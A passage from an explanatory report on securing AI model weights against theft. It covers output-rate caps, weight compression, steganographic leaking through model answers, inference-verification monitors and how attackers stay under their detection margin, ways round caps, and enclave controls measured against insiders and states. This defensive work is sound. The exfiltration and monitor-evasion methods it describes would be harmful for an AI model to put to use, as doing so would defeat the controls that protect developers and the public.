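| Cap of 100 MB a day | 27 years | 2 days |

The difference in how much must be copied hardly matters on an uncapped network link, because both thefts finish before anyone could react. When outgoing data is capped, that difference determines whether a theft succeeds. The cap works without anyone recognising the thief, what he has broken into or how he disguises the data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, gives the principle that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, no thief can have taken more than 10 GB.

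To set a cap, a defender needs the size of the file (*S*), the factor by which a thief might compress it (*k*) and the time for which it stays useful (*L*). The cap is then

*R* = *S* / (*k* × *L*)

For 1 TB, tenfold compression and one year, this gives 100 GB divided by 365 days, or about 274 MB a day. A thief who took the whole allowance every day, leaving none for honest users, would finish as the model lost its value. Other assumptions give these caps for a 1 TB model:

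| Compression by the thief | Useful for six months | Useful for one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 GB a day | 2.7 GB a day |
| Tenfold | 548 MB a day | 274 MB a day |
| Hundredfold | 55 MB a day | 27 MB a day |

A shorter useful life for the weights allows a looser cap on outgoing data, so a defender who is unsure how long they will stay useful should assume a longer life. The defender should also set the cap well below the calculated figure. If the weights stay useful for a year, a thief who finishes copying them in 11 months still has a month of advantage.

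The same formula doesn't give a workable cap for the health table. If the records stay sensitive for 50 years, the cap has to be 11 kilobytes a day even if the thief doesn't compress the data, and an honest researcher's results are about that size. A limit on volume therefore can't separate theft from honest use. A single patient's row is 400 bytes and fits under any workable cap, so UK Biobank's size limit couldn't replace output checking. Large genetic datasets are harder to copy in full, but the theft of one person's genome is still a serious loss to that person.

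### How far a thief can compress the weights

The cap depends heavily on the compression factor. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those models have to work straight away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later, and Brown and colleagues designed their compression method for this case. It divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list, then repeats this on the remaining errors. Only the lists and the matches need to leave the building. After the theft, the thief rebuilds the model and trains it briefly to recover what it has lost.

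They tried this on two small open models, originally stored at 16 bits per weight. They measured the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight after compression | Score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
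| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 1.5 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

For the smaller model, they claim sixteenfold compression with almost no loss in performance, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold. The larger model lost 22 points even though it was compressed less. But they repaired it with only a twentieth as much training text, so the comparison is unfair to the method and doesn't show whether the model's size or the shorter repair caused the loss.

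The claim of compression near 100-fold rests on weaker evidence. When a model with 70 billion weights was compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, the rebuilt weights stayed close to the originals, but the rebuilt model's abilities were not fully tested. There were also signs that larger models compress better, which would favour the thief as models grow.

These ratios start from 16 bits a weight, but the 1 TB file in the example already uses 8. Compressing that file tenfold leaves 0.8 bits a weight, between the second and third rows of the table. Compressing the smallest model that far would probably degrade it noticeably. Tenfold is therefore a fairly cautious assumption given the compression levels tested, but a defender who wants to allow for untested compression to 0.1 bits a weight has to cut the cap to about 34 MB a day.

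Defenders might try to make weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues retrained a model to do this, but it raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10%. They also examined a proposal to keep rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. A thief can undo much of this rearranging with standard matrix algebra. Brown and colleagues recovered a useful layer quickly, although rebuilding an entire model this way looked much harder.

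### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who has taken over the server that runs a model can hide pieces of the weights in the answers it sends to users, for example by choosing between two equally natural words to signal a 0 or a 1. This technique, called steganography, lets him send the weights out without opening a suspicious connection.

Brown and colleagues estimate how long such a theft would take with the formula

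*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where *M* is the size of the model, *c* is the fraction that remains after compression, *E* is the data each user receives per day, *N* is the number of fake accounts the thief runs, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. They assume 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 TB, and 200,000 fake accounts among 100 million users, with a tenth of the output available for hiding data. Their figures give these times:

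| What each user receives per day | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Ten pages of text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |

They also assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day, so the thief's chance of finishing is (1 − 0.001) to the power of *T*. With text alone, compression raises that chance from about 0.25% to 83%. These are rough estimates. The fixed chance of detection leaves out the extra notice that a busier thief might attract, and the computing he would need to compress the model on the victim's own servers. Even so, they show that a service that sends images leaks far faster than one that sends text.

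Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking the answers themselves. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so someone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the choice. A separate trusted server repeats the choices for answers leaving the building and flags tokens that the model should not have produced. Checking a finished answer takes less computing than writing it.

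The check can't be exact, because chips round numbers slightly differently and honest answers sometimes fail to match. A thief can hide data within that margin. On a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues cut the information he could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, which slows him at least 200-fold. For a 1 TB model whose service sends out 1,000 GB a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. (They write the traffic as gigabits, but the calculation works only with gigabytes.)

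If the thief can also compress that 1 TB tenfold, the 200 days shrink to 20. The check also fails if he controls the checking server, and Rinberg and colleagues don't claim that it stops a model from revealing its weights as part of its intended behaviour. They tested models of 3 to 30 billion weights, which are far smaller than the leading ones.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a way to run such checks continuously. Its test adds up evidence after every answer and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. On four models, it quickly caught attackers who didn't know the seed. Some attackers who knew the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 answers.

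If a thief can send out 0.03 bits per token, an illustrative rate, he needs about 27 trillion tokens to steal a 100 GB compressed model. That would take over 7,000 years on a research service that produces 10 million tokens a day. On a public service that produces a trillion a day, it would take 27 days if he stayed unnoticed. A 32-byte encryption key needs only about 8,500 tokens, which either service produces almost at once. Output checks of this kind can make bulk theft very slow, but they don't prevent the theft of short secrets.

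### The limits laboratories use

In May 2025, Anthropic publicly described its own limits on outgoing data as "preliminary" and more experimental than the other security measures it was adding. Setting them up forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect intruders. It hoped to lower the limits over time until an attacker who had already broken in would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. It thought it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

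In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the limits slow the theft of several terabytes and make it easier to detect. Neither description gives a rate, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. The August report still lists limits on outgoing data among ten controls, according to ai.rud.is, but Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six. Withholding weak points from attackers is sensible, but it also leaves outside researchers and regulators unable to tell whether the limits would delay a theft by a day or a year.

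An Anthropic employee co-wrote the paper by Rinberg and colleagues, and the company has since built a prototype that checks whether its public service's answers come from a particular set of weights. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reports that it also began signing all model output that passes through its internal systems, which has revealed one rare and harmless fault. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built trial versions to measure how much they slow its staff, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It gave less attention to physical security in those trials, but added a separate goal for the physical security of its data centres.

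The SL5 draft goes furthest, calling for hardware to enforce the cap at the edge of each Weight Enclave so that it holds even if nobody notices the attack. Each laboratory would calculate its own rate. The draft acknowledges that the cap works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. To keep outputs small, it suggests processing results inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves.

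### Research services and public chat products

A research service can easily meet that condition. If 50 researchers share the cap of 274 MB a day, each gets about 5.5 MB, or some 1,800 pages of plain text at Brown and colleagues' rate of 3,000 bytes a page. That is ample for tables, charts and written findings.

Activations, the numbers a model computes internally, use up the allowance much faster. A model with 100 layers that produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer for every token would generate 2 MB of activations per token. The whole group's daily allowance would then cover about 137 tokens, or a short paragraph. Researchers would have to analyse activations inside the enclave and take out only the results, as the epidemiologist already does with her patients' records.

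A public chat product can't work under a cap of 274 MB a day. On Brown and colleagues' assumptions, 100 million users who each read ten pages of text a day would together receive 3 TB a day, three times the size of the 1 TB model. The cap would allow each user fewer than three bytes. Even if the company compressed the text a hundredfold, it would still send out 30 GB a day, more than a hundred times the cap. The company therefore has to allow enough traffic for a theft and rely on telling stolen weights apart from ordinary answers.

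*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial way around this. Text usually compresses better than weights, so a company that compresses its answers can lower the cap without hurting users as much. The most capable model could have a very tight cap and send only short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply. A thief who broke into the weaker model's server would still be limited by the stronger model's cap.

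### Ways round a cap

A cap has to apply to the total data leaving all sites and accounts. If a laboratory keeps the same weights in ten places and allows each 274 MB a day, a thief inside all ten can take the compressed copy in 37 days instead of a year. Rinberg and colleagues describe an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the model. The laboratory also has to add up what each researcher takes out over a project, because many small outputs together might let someone reconstruct weights or distil the model.

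A network cap also does not stop anyone from carrying out a disk. A 1 TB model fits on a drive smaller than a phone, and a compressed copy fits on a memory stick. Brown and colleagues exclude this kind of theft from their calculations because it does not use the network. The SL5 standard requires laboratories to send anything above the cap on encrypted physical media, so staff would sometimes carry whole models out of the building. The security of those models would depend on who holds the encryption keys and who handles the drives.

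The attacker may also be able to change the cap. If it is a setting on a router, an intruder with the administrator's password can raise it, take the weights in 13 minutes and lower it again. A cap built into hardware that nobody can change over the network prevents this, but somebody still has to choose the rate, install the device and approve exceptions. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. A state that can recruit the person who grants those exceptions can take the weights without compressing them or waiting a year.

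## Testing each enclave control against each attacker

A cap on outgoing data limits every attacker equally. Most other controls in a health data enclave act on a particular person, through their record, signature, screen or the files they request, so whether these controls work depends on who the attacker is.

Suppose an AI laboratory runs a research service that holds a 1 TB model. Four university researchers want to know whether the model hides knowledge of dangerous chemistry when someone tests it. Each has a remote desktop inside the service, with an open model for trying out code. When the code works, they submit it. Staff look it over and run it on a separate machine that holds the secret weights, and the results come back to the researchers' desktops. Before any file can leave the service, a checker reads it. Five people threaten this arrangement:

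- A careless researcher on the team has a deadline and cuts corners.
- A curious researcher on the team wants to see things the project doesn't need, such as how the laboratory built the model, but has no plan to sell them.
- A bribed researcher on the team takes money from a rival company for whatever he can bring out.
- A criminal has an honest researcher's login, or controls her laptop.
- A state has won over one of the service's administrators, or has tampered with software from one of its suppliers.

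A control may stop one of these attackers, so that he has to find another route. It may slow him by taking more of his time or raising his risk. Or it may only record what he did, for someone to find later.

In a 2022 study, Kavianpour and colleagues describe in detail how enclaves apply such controls. They invited 73 people from 42 organisations (22 British and 20 overseas) and interviewed the 22 people who agreed. The findings cover 19 enclaves, 16 in Britain and three in Canada, Australia and Europe. Each interview took about two hours, under a non-disclosure agreement, and most interviewees were technical staff. Some figures count the 22 people and others the 19 enclaves, so the totals vary. Groups like OpenSAFELY, whose users submit code without seeing the data, all declined to take part, so the study omits the design closest to a service for weights.

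### Vetting and the number of people

Vetting relies on a person's past to predict what she will do, and on the approved person being the one at the keyboard. Of the 22 interviewees, 14 said their enclave admits only researchers from approved organisations, and two of those 14 said the organisation must be in the enclave's own country. Training is compulsory at 17 of 20 enclaves. Two enclaves ask for a separate body to accredit the researcher's qualifications and experience. One data owner, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, asks for government security clearance.

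Vetting and training help most with the careless researcher, who learns the rules in training. They don't identify the curious researcher, because nothing in a CV reveals him. The bribed researcher may have been honest when he applied, so only repeated checks might catch the change. The criminal gets through by using the account of a researcher who passed the checks. The administrator working for a state never applied as a researcher, so vetting affects him only if it covers the laboratory's own staff.

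Large groups are a problem even when nearly everyone is honest. If a fraction *p* of approved people are hostile, the chance that a group of *n* contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one person in 10,000 is hostile, the chance that a group includes at least one hostile person is about 10% for 1,000 people and 86% for 20,000. The last column below assumes that better vetting removes 90% of hostile people.

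| People with access | 1 in 10,000 hostile | After better vetting, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 18% |

The largest group is realistic, since SC Media puts the number of researchers locked out of UK Biobank's platform at more than 20,000. The rate is an assumption, but it is close to the three known listings among the 28,582 researchers whom UK Biobank emailed. (In two of those three cases the seller was not an approved person at all, so the match is rough.)

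Cutting the group from 20,000 to 50 does far more than improving the vetting. It also avoids rejecting many honest applicants. If the better check wrongly failed one honest applicant in a hundred, it would turn away about 200 honest people among 20,000 applicants to catch two hostile ones.

The formula assumes that hostile people arrive by chance, but a state chooses the team it wants to reach, then sends someone to join it or bribes someone already there. If that raises the rate of hostile users to one in 100, a service with only 50 users has a 39% chance of having at least one. Keeping the number of users small still helps, because each one is a possible recruit, but the 0.5% in the table doesn't apply to a target that a state has chosen.

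When vetting fails, the operator finds out only from other evidence, such as a log, a suspicious file or, in UK Biobank's case, an email from a stranger. Staff can check with little effort whether a researcher has lent out her login by calling her and asking what her account ran last week. If someone else was using it, she will struggle to answer. Culnane and colleagues make a related point about projects, that assessing them is worthwhile only if somebody keeps reassessing them.

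### Contracts and sanctions

Fifteen of the interviewees said that researchers sign an agreement not to misuse the environment or the data, and a senior member of the researcher's institution signs it too. Penalties range from compulsory retraining to losing a job. One interviewee thought fines were a useful deterrent.

A contract works if the operator can identify the person who broke it and that person has something to lose. Both are true of the careless and the curious researcher, who would risk a career for very little. A contract deters a bribed researcher only if the expected penalty outweighs the bribe, and stolen weights may sell for so much that no penalty is large enough. If a criminal hijacks a researcher's access, an investigation starts with the researcher, because she signed the contract. A contract with researchers does not deter a state.

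After the April listings, UK Biobank suspended the three Chinese institutions linked to the sellers, according to The Straits Times' *‘Unacceptable abuse’*. UK Biobank's chief executive called the sellers' actions "a clear breach of the contract they signed", as quoted in Financial Express' *Medical data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale*. But two of the sellers were apparently outside the approved projects, so they may well not have signed a contract.

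That has some value, because a hospital that could lose access for all its researchers has a reason to watch who uses their accounts. But the penalty comes after the data has leaked, and it also punishes honest colleagues. According to Caixin, UK Biobank now intends to punish violations more firmly and look for them more actively. Looking for them matters more, because nobody at UK Biobank had noticed the listings.

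The early signs that contracts are failing are mundane, such as an agreement that expires while the account stays open or an institution that doesn't answer a letter about deletion. About 700 institutions were in that position with UK Biobank. SC Media reports that some researchers remain barred because they haven't removed participants' data from their private code repositories, so even a ban hasn't made them comply.

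### The remote desktop as a way out

Enclaves turn off the shared clipboard, printing and external drives, so the researcher with a deadline can't copy a table to her laptop. These controls work very well against carelessness. Some enclaves also try to block pasting, but a knowledgeable user can easily get around that.

The control works only if the user does not copy what she sees by some other means and her own computer has not been compromised. Arenas and colleagues accept that nobody can fully prevent automated screen capture. Culnane and colleagues agree, though they expect it to be costly and risky for the thief. One enclave in the interview study runs software that detects when a user starts a screenshot tool on her laptop.

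Weights seem safer than patient records against copying from a screen. A screen that shows 5,000 characters and changes once a second leaks 5 kilobytes a second. At that rate, the 200 MB health table from the earlier example would take 11 hours to copy, and a 1 TB model compressed to 100 GB would take 231 days of continuous copying.

But a remote desktop sends pictures, which can carry much more data than readable characters. At an illustrative one megabit a second, a desktop sends out 3.6 GB in an eight-hour day, 13 times the 274 MB a day that the example cap allows the whole research group. In the worst case, someone who could fill the picture with weights would need one account and 28 working days to take them out. So the desktop, the main barrier in a health data enclave, may let out more data than any other route in an enclave for weights, and a cap that counts only exported files does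 not limit it.

The remedy is to put the desktop outside the barrier around the machine that holds the weights. Results would then leave that machine only through the cap and the checker, and the desktop would show only what the service had already released. This also protects against the curious researcher, who in the ordinary design can look at anything her code returns. The drawback is that somebody has to check the result of every experiment, whereas an ordinary enclave checks only the few files that a team wants to publish.

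At Tier 3, the restricted network of the Turing design accepts no remote connections, so a criminal cannot use a stolen password from another country. Some of the interviewed operators accept connections only from listed network addresses or particular countries, which has a similar effect. These controls do not stop a criminal who controls the managed computer in the office, because the honest researcher's login gives him access.

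Operators can watch for sessions that run through the night or scroll at a steady speed that doesn't look like reading. If data from the enclave turns up outside and matches no export on the list, the control has failed.

### Approved software and submitted code

An enclave usually limits the software its users can run, and it relies on someone's judgement of code they didn't write. At Tier 2, Arenas and colleagues offer researchers a copy of the full public library of packages (ready-made pieces of software), running up to six weeks behind the original. The delay gives other people time to find malicious code, but it also postpones security fixes, so critical ones go through quickly. At Tier 3, they allow only listed packages and suggest choosing these by properties that are easy to audit, such as how many developers and users a package has, whether its source code is available and how often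 it is updated.

Enclave operators know that malicious code has occasionally got into official packages, but they rate the risk as low because the environment has no internet connection. That is reasonable against most criminals, and the list of approved packages does stop a careless researcher from installing whatever she finds. The list works badly against a state, because a popular, well-maintained package passes every test for approval. A state that manages to tamper with one gets its code delivered to the enclave with approval. Some software also needs an administrator to install it, so code from outside runs with an administrator's powers.

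The researchers' own code needs a separate check. Of the 19 enclaves, 12 let users bring in both code and data, and three more allow code with restrictions. Staff typically read the code, scan it for viruses, analyse it with automated tools and test it in a sandbox, a sealed-off space. Some interviewees thought these checks were less necessary when researchers were trained and trusted.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that, on a service that runs submitted code, a user who can't see the data has a reason to hide individual records inside a regression, the standard method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. But they say any check of the code would expose him, because the steps he would need have no genuine statistical use.

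The argument fails for weights. Research on a model's internals consists largely of reading weights and activations, transforming them and saving the result, and a thief's code would do the same. Asking whether a step could have an honest purpose doesn't help the reviewer, because the answer is nearly always yes. The reviewer can get a more definite answer by checking how many numbers the script writes out and whether the project needs that many. If a script writes a million numbers to support a table of 20, the reviewer should call the researcher.

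A failure here shows up as software that differs from the version staff approved. For example, a package's digital fingerprint may not match the approved copy's, or a program that should only do arithmetic may try to open a network connection.

### Checking outputs that nobody can read

Output checking assumes that a person can read the result. Ritchie and colleagues explain that the statisticians who developed it sorted results into safe and unsafe kinds. Frequency tables are unsafe because a cell may contain only one person, so someone has to inspect each table. Regression results are generally safe. Each coefficient summarises everybody in the data, and adding one patient changes all the coefficients, so an attacker can't isolate that patient by subtracting one result from another. A checker need only look for a few exceptions, such as a regression that reproduces a frequency table.

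A trained machine-learning model looks like a very large regression, so a checker might expect it to be safe too. But a large statistical model has perhaps a hundred coefficients, not millions in an unreadable file. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, list what such a file may contain:

- the architecture, meaning how the parts of the model connect
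- the parameters that training has set
- configuration details, which can include the names of variables in the data
- the state of the training process when it stopped
- for some kinds of model, a subset of the training data itself

The last item can apply to honest researchers. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, compares new cases with some of the cases it learned from, so its file has to include those cases. A researcher who exports one may not know that the file contains patient data.

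A model file can leak patient information even if it contains no raw records. Models tend to make more confident predictions on cases from their training data. In a membership inference attack, an outsider who already has someone's details uses this to test whether that person was in the data. In a model inversion attack, the outsider uses the model's predictions to infer facts about people in the training data, such as a patient's condition, which may be what the enclave was protecting.

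Jefferson and colleagues count checkers as a source of risk, along with unwitting researchers, malicious researchers and outside attackers. Most checkers know little about machine learning, so they are "asked to check things that they do not understand". A checker's approval of a model file is therefore little evidence that the file is safe.

The interviews support this. Of the 22 interviewees, five allowed AI models to be exported, eight prohibited it and five would consider it. Nine said that algorithms, software and scripts were very hard to check, because a malicious person can hide individual records in them. Yet 14 of the 19 enclaves let researchers export source code, which can also contain hidden records. Only two interviewees used automated tools to check exports, and none believed that software could yet replace human checkers. UK Biobank, which is building an automated checker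 for 2027, will have to show that this has changed.

#### What a small file could carry out of a weights service

The chemistry team wants to take a table and a set of probes out of the enclave. The probes are small classifiers the team used to tell, from the model's activations, when the model knew an answer it didn't give. The table shows how often this worked. If the model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 numbers at each, one simple probe per layer comes to a million numbers in total, or 4 MB.

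A person can read the table but not the probes, which also fit within a researcher's daily share of the example cap, about 5.5 MB. A thief who hid weights in probe files would need 25,000 of them to move a compressed 100 GB model, which would take 68 years at one a day.

The 4 MB cap does not protect short secrets. A file that size can hold 125,000 encryption keys, a large amount of source code, or more than a thousand pages of the model's answers, which a rival could use for distillation. In a weights service, the cap protects the weights, and output checking has to protect the smaller secrets. Checking is harder because it has to find a few bytes in a file of a million numbers.

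Several remedies from health research partly apply to model weights. Ritchie and colleagues suggest making users show that a model came from running a particular piece of code. Staff could run the team's approved script themselves and compare the two files, which would expose anything somebody added afterwards but not a trick in the script itself. Small differences in how chips round numbers may also keep honest files from matching exactly. Jefferson and colleagues suggest holding back part of the data, for example 10%, so that checkers can test a model independently. Staff could also hold back some of the chemistry questions to check that the probes work, but a working probe can still carry hidden data.

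Ritchie and colleagues also point out that researchers rarely ask to export a trained model, so enclave staff have time to review each request thoroughly. Researchers who study the internals of AI models may produce new probes every day. For them, a blunt rule is probably better. Files that aren't human-readable would stay inside, where other approved researchers could use them, and only short tables and charts would leave. Outsiders then couldn't rerun the work, which would be a loss to science.

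A researcher can hide only a little data in a readable table of 20 percentages, and a checker can round the figures to leave even less room. A strict rule that results must be readable therefore slows down the bribed researcher and the criminal. It does not stop an administrator who works for a state, because the administrator copies the storage and never submits a file for checking. The state may also recruit a checker. Arenas and colleagues would use unpaid volunteers as checkers, often from the same institution, who need only have no immediate interest in the project's results. For highly sensitive data, some enclaves have several people check each file, and a weights service should do at least that.

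An operator can measure how well its checkers work by adding test files with hidden data to their queue and counting how many they catch. Without such tests, the only sign of poor checking may be a checker who approves everything quickly.

### Audit logs

A log is useful only if someone who knows what normal use looks like reads it and the attacker cannot change it. The log itself does not block an attack.

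Thirteen of the 19 enclaves keep a copy of whatever researchers export, which is the most useful record when a file turns up for sale. One enclave records whole sessions, down to keystrokes, and two others log everything from login to logout. The best-equipped enclaves send an immediate alert with the user's name, network address and file size whenever something goes through the export channel. Many enclaves have little or no automated auditing. Some interviewees said they couldn't see what researchers had done inside, or tell when a study had drifted from its approved purpose.

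That affects how much weight to give another finding, that none of the operators reported an incident serious enough to notify the authorities. Two interviewees mentioned procedural lapses, such as a request to export something forbidden. In another case, staff withdrew a table they had supplied because its column for hospital names included some private addresses. These are the mistakes one would expect from honest people, and operators who wanted to hide an incident could have declined the interview instead of lying. But 15 of the 22 said they knew of no gaps in their export checks, while others among the 22 described screen capture, hidden data and missing audit trails. Operators who can't see what their users do would have no theft to report even if one had occurred.

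False alarms also increase with the number of users. Suppose an alarm wrongly flags one honest session in a hundred. A service with 50 researchers who each log in 250 times a year gets 125 false alarms, and one person can follow up all of them. A platform with 20,000 researchers who log in as often gets 50,000, and the staff will start ignoring them.

In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, a commentary on the UK Biobank listings, Inoue (2026) argues that logging has to connect to institutions that answer for how people use the data after approval. This makes sense for the researchers in the chemistry team, because the university can question them about an odd entry. But the log records the criminal's activity under someone else's name. An administrator may be able to edit the log, so a copy has to go to a system he can't reach. A mismatch between the two copies is the best sign that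 the log has failed.

### Network isolation

At Tier 2 and above, Arenas and colleagues build a separate environment for each phase of a project, cut it off from the internet, and delete its storage when the project ends. Most of the interviewed operators also give each user a separate virtual machine. A few let several users share one system, which uses the hardware more efficiently but makes it easier for malicious code to reach another project.

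Isolation stops a careless researcher from uploading results to a public site by habit. It limits a bribed researcher or a criminal to taking data out through the screen and the export channel, which is much safer than an open connection. Of the seven controls, only isolation works against a tampered package, because malicious code that can't send anything out or receive orders is much less useful to whoever planted it.

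Isolation relies on having no exceptions, and every enclave has some. Users connect from outside, software updates come in, results go out, and administrators need a way to make repairs. The Turing design limits the damage from a compromised administrator by separating the accounts that build the infrastructure from those that run the systems inside it. Its management software also acts only with the permissions of the person logged in. Even so, a state that controls the right administrator can get a connection opened. If a separate system is monitoring outgoing connections, a single unexplained one is enough to show that isolation has failed.

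### The controls side by side

The table describes the ordinary design, in which the desktop shows whatever the code returns.

| Control | Careless researcher | Curious researcher | Bribed researcher | Criminal with a stolen login | State with an administrator or supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and training | Slows | Hardly any effect | Slows | No effect | Slows, if it covers staff |
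| Contracts and sanctions | Slows | Slows | Slows, if he would lose more than he gains | No effect | No effect |
| Remote desktop without copy and paste | Stops | Slows | Slows | Slows | No effect |
| Approved software and code review | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | No effect, and may deliver the attack |
| Checking of readable results | Stops | No effect on looking | Slows | Slows | No effect |
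| Checking of model files | Slows | No effect on looking | Hardly any effect | Hardly any effect | No effect |
| Audit logs | Records | Records | Records | Records the wrong person | Records, if he can't reach the copy |
| Network isolation | Stops | Stops removal, not looking | Slows | Slows | Slows |

If seven controls each caught an attacker half the time and failed independently, together they would let through fewer than one attacker in a hundred. They don't fail independently against the criminal, because vetting, contracts and logs are all tied to the name on the account. One stolen login defeats all three, and the remaining four controls would let through one attacker in 16. Culnane and colleagues had this kind of dependence in mind when they compared the Five Safes to a house of cards.

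The last column shows weak protection because six of the controls govern the researcher's route to the weights, which the administrator doesn't use. Making those controls stricter would burden researchers without making it harder for the administrator to reach the weights.

### The argument from fewer copies

Someone who favors enclaves can accept all of this and still want one, because even imperfect controls reduce how many copies exist and how many people can reach them.

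Financial Express reports that UK Biobank let researchers download health data to their own systems until 2024, and that security experts had warned for years that data is hard to control once downloaded. About 1,500 institutions had permission. If each of 1,500 copies had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, at least one would leak in 78% of years. A single central copy ten times as likely to leak as any one of them would still be safe in 99 years out of 100. Even Culnane and colleagues accept that a remote enclave makes losing the whole file less likely.

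Smaller groups also make the other controls affordable. A $1 million vetting budget allows $50 per person for 20,000 people, or $20,000 per person for 50.

For weights, the case for an enclave depends on what it replaces. If a laboratory would otherwise send the files to outside researchers, as Meta did with LLaMA, even a mediocre enclave is plainly safer. If the laboratory would otherwise give outsiders no access, the enclave removes no copies and gives attackers more ways in, through four researchers, their laptops, an export channel and perhaps some new administrators. That added risk may be worth accepting for independent research on dangerous models, but the enclave is not a gain in security.

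A third possibility, which gets less attention, is that a laboratory could move its own staff into the enclave as well. If 1,000 employees can reach the weights today and 50 could afterwards, the chance that at least one of them is hostile falls from about 10% to 0.5% at the rate used above. Outside researchers could then join the same system, and far fewer people would still have access than before.

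The argument for keeping fewer copies is weaker against a state, which needs only one copy and can choose which to attack. Fewer copies mean fewer places to break into and fewer people to recruit, but they also make each remaining place a more valuable target. Suppose ten laboratories each hold one model and have a 5% chance of losing it in a given year. Moving all ten models into one shared facility with the same 5% chance leaves the expected loss at half a model a year, but a single breach would now lose all ten, which would justify a much more expensive attack. A shared enclave therefore has to be considerably harder to break into than the laboratories it replaces. Its security against a break-in depends far more on its hardware, building and administrators than on how it treats researchers.

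## Adding protection against states, and what it costs researchers

A state that has recruited one of an enclave's administrators can bypass most of the enclave's controls, because those controls govern the researchers. To stop such an attacker, an AI laboratory has to assume that it is already compromised. Someone may be listening on the network, a supplier may have shipped a tampered part, or an employee may be working for the attacker. The laboratory's defences must still keep the weights from leaving the building.

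Some laboratories start well short of this. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. Even RAND's SL2, the level meant to stop a single capable hacker, allows weights only on servers.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 contain

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. These are the additions that matter most for weights:

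| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to stop | Crime syndicates and insiders | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Stored weights | A few central stores on dedicated machines | Isolated storage, with a hardware limit on output | A network with no outside connection |
| Weights in use | Software that makes copying hard | Encryption while in use | Defences against signals that leak from the machine |
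| Staff | Insider threat programme | Occasional integrity tests | Nobody enters unsupervised |
| Suppliers | As secure as the laboratory | Audited code, and a strict list of permitted software | In-house or extremely reliable suppliers only |
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

At SL3, RAND wants defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or skills. They may be employees or know of software flaws that the vendor hasn't found. The laboratory gives them less to attack by never letting staff handle the weight files. Staff use the weights only through a small program that performs set operations, such as running a prompt.

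From SL4 up, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, so a physical device has to limit output.

The layers in the last row help only if defeating one doesn't make the next easier to defeat. If the same administrator can switch off all eight, the laboratory effectively has one layer, just as a single stolen login defeats several enclave controls at once.

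RAND says SL3 and SL4 systems can "likely" stop the attackers they are designed for, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected laboratories to need help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some said the number of people with access to weights had to fall to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

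### The measures, and the attacker each one answers

Isolated networks are a defense against attackers who work over the internet. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a version 0.1 draft, describes a network with no outside connection for developing, training and internally using the protected models. Inside it is a stricter zone, made up of Weight Enclaves. In the outer zone, experiments written by AI models can run in confined machines without full human review. In a Weight Enclave, staff must test and cryptographically sign anything before it runs, and interactive coding is forbidden. The draft places research on a model's internals in Weight Enclaves.

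Offices and data centres in different cities have to exchange data. The drafters put two encryption devices from different manufacturers in a row on each link, so that if one has a back door, the other still protects the data. They list whether even this is safe over long distances as an open question. Weight Enclaves at different sites may not connect directly, so a laboratory that trains one model across several sites might have to carry disks between them every day or give up training across sites.

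An isolated computer also gives off radio waves, and a nearby spy with a good receiver may learn something from them. The draft therefore puts the protected machines in shielded, windowless rooms, and the Weight Enclave machines in racks that weaken emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Cameras, microphones and wireless devices stay outside.

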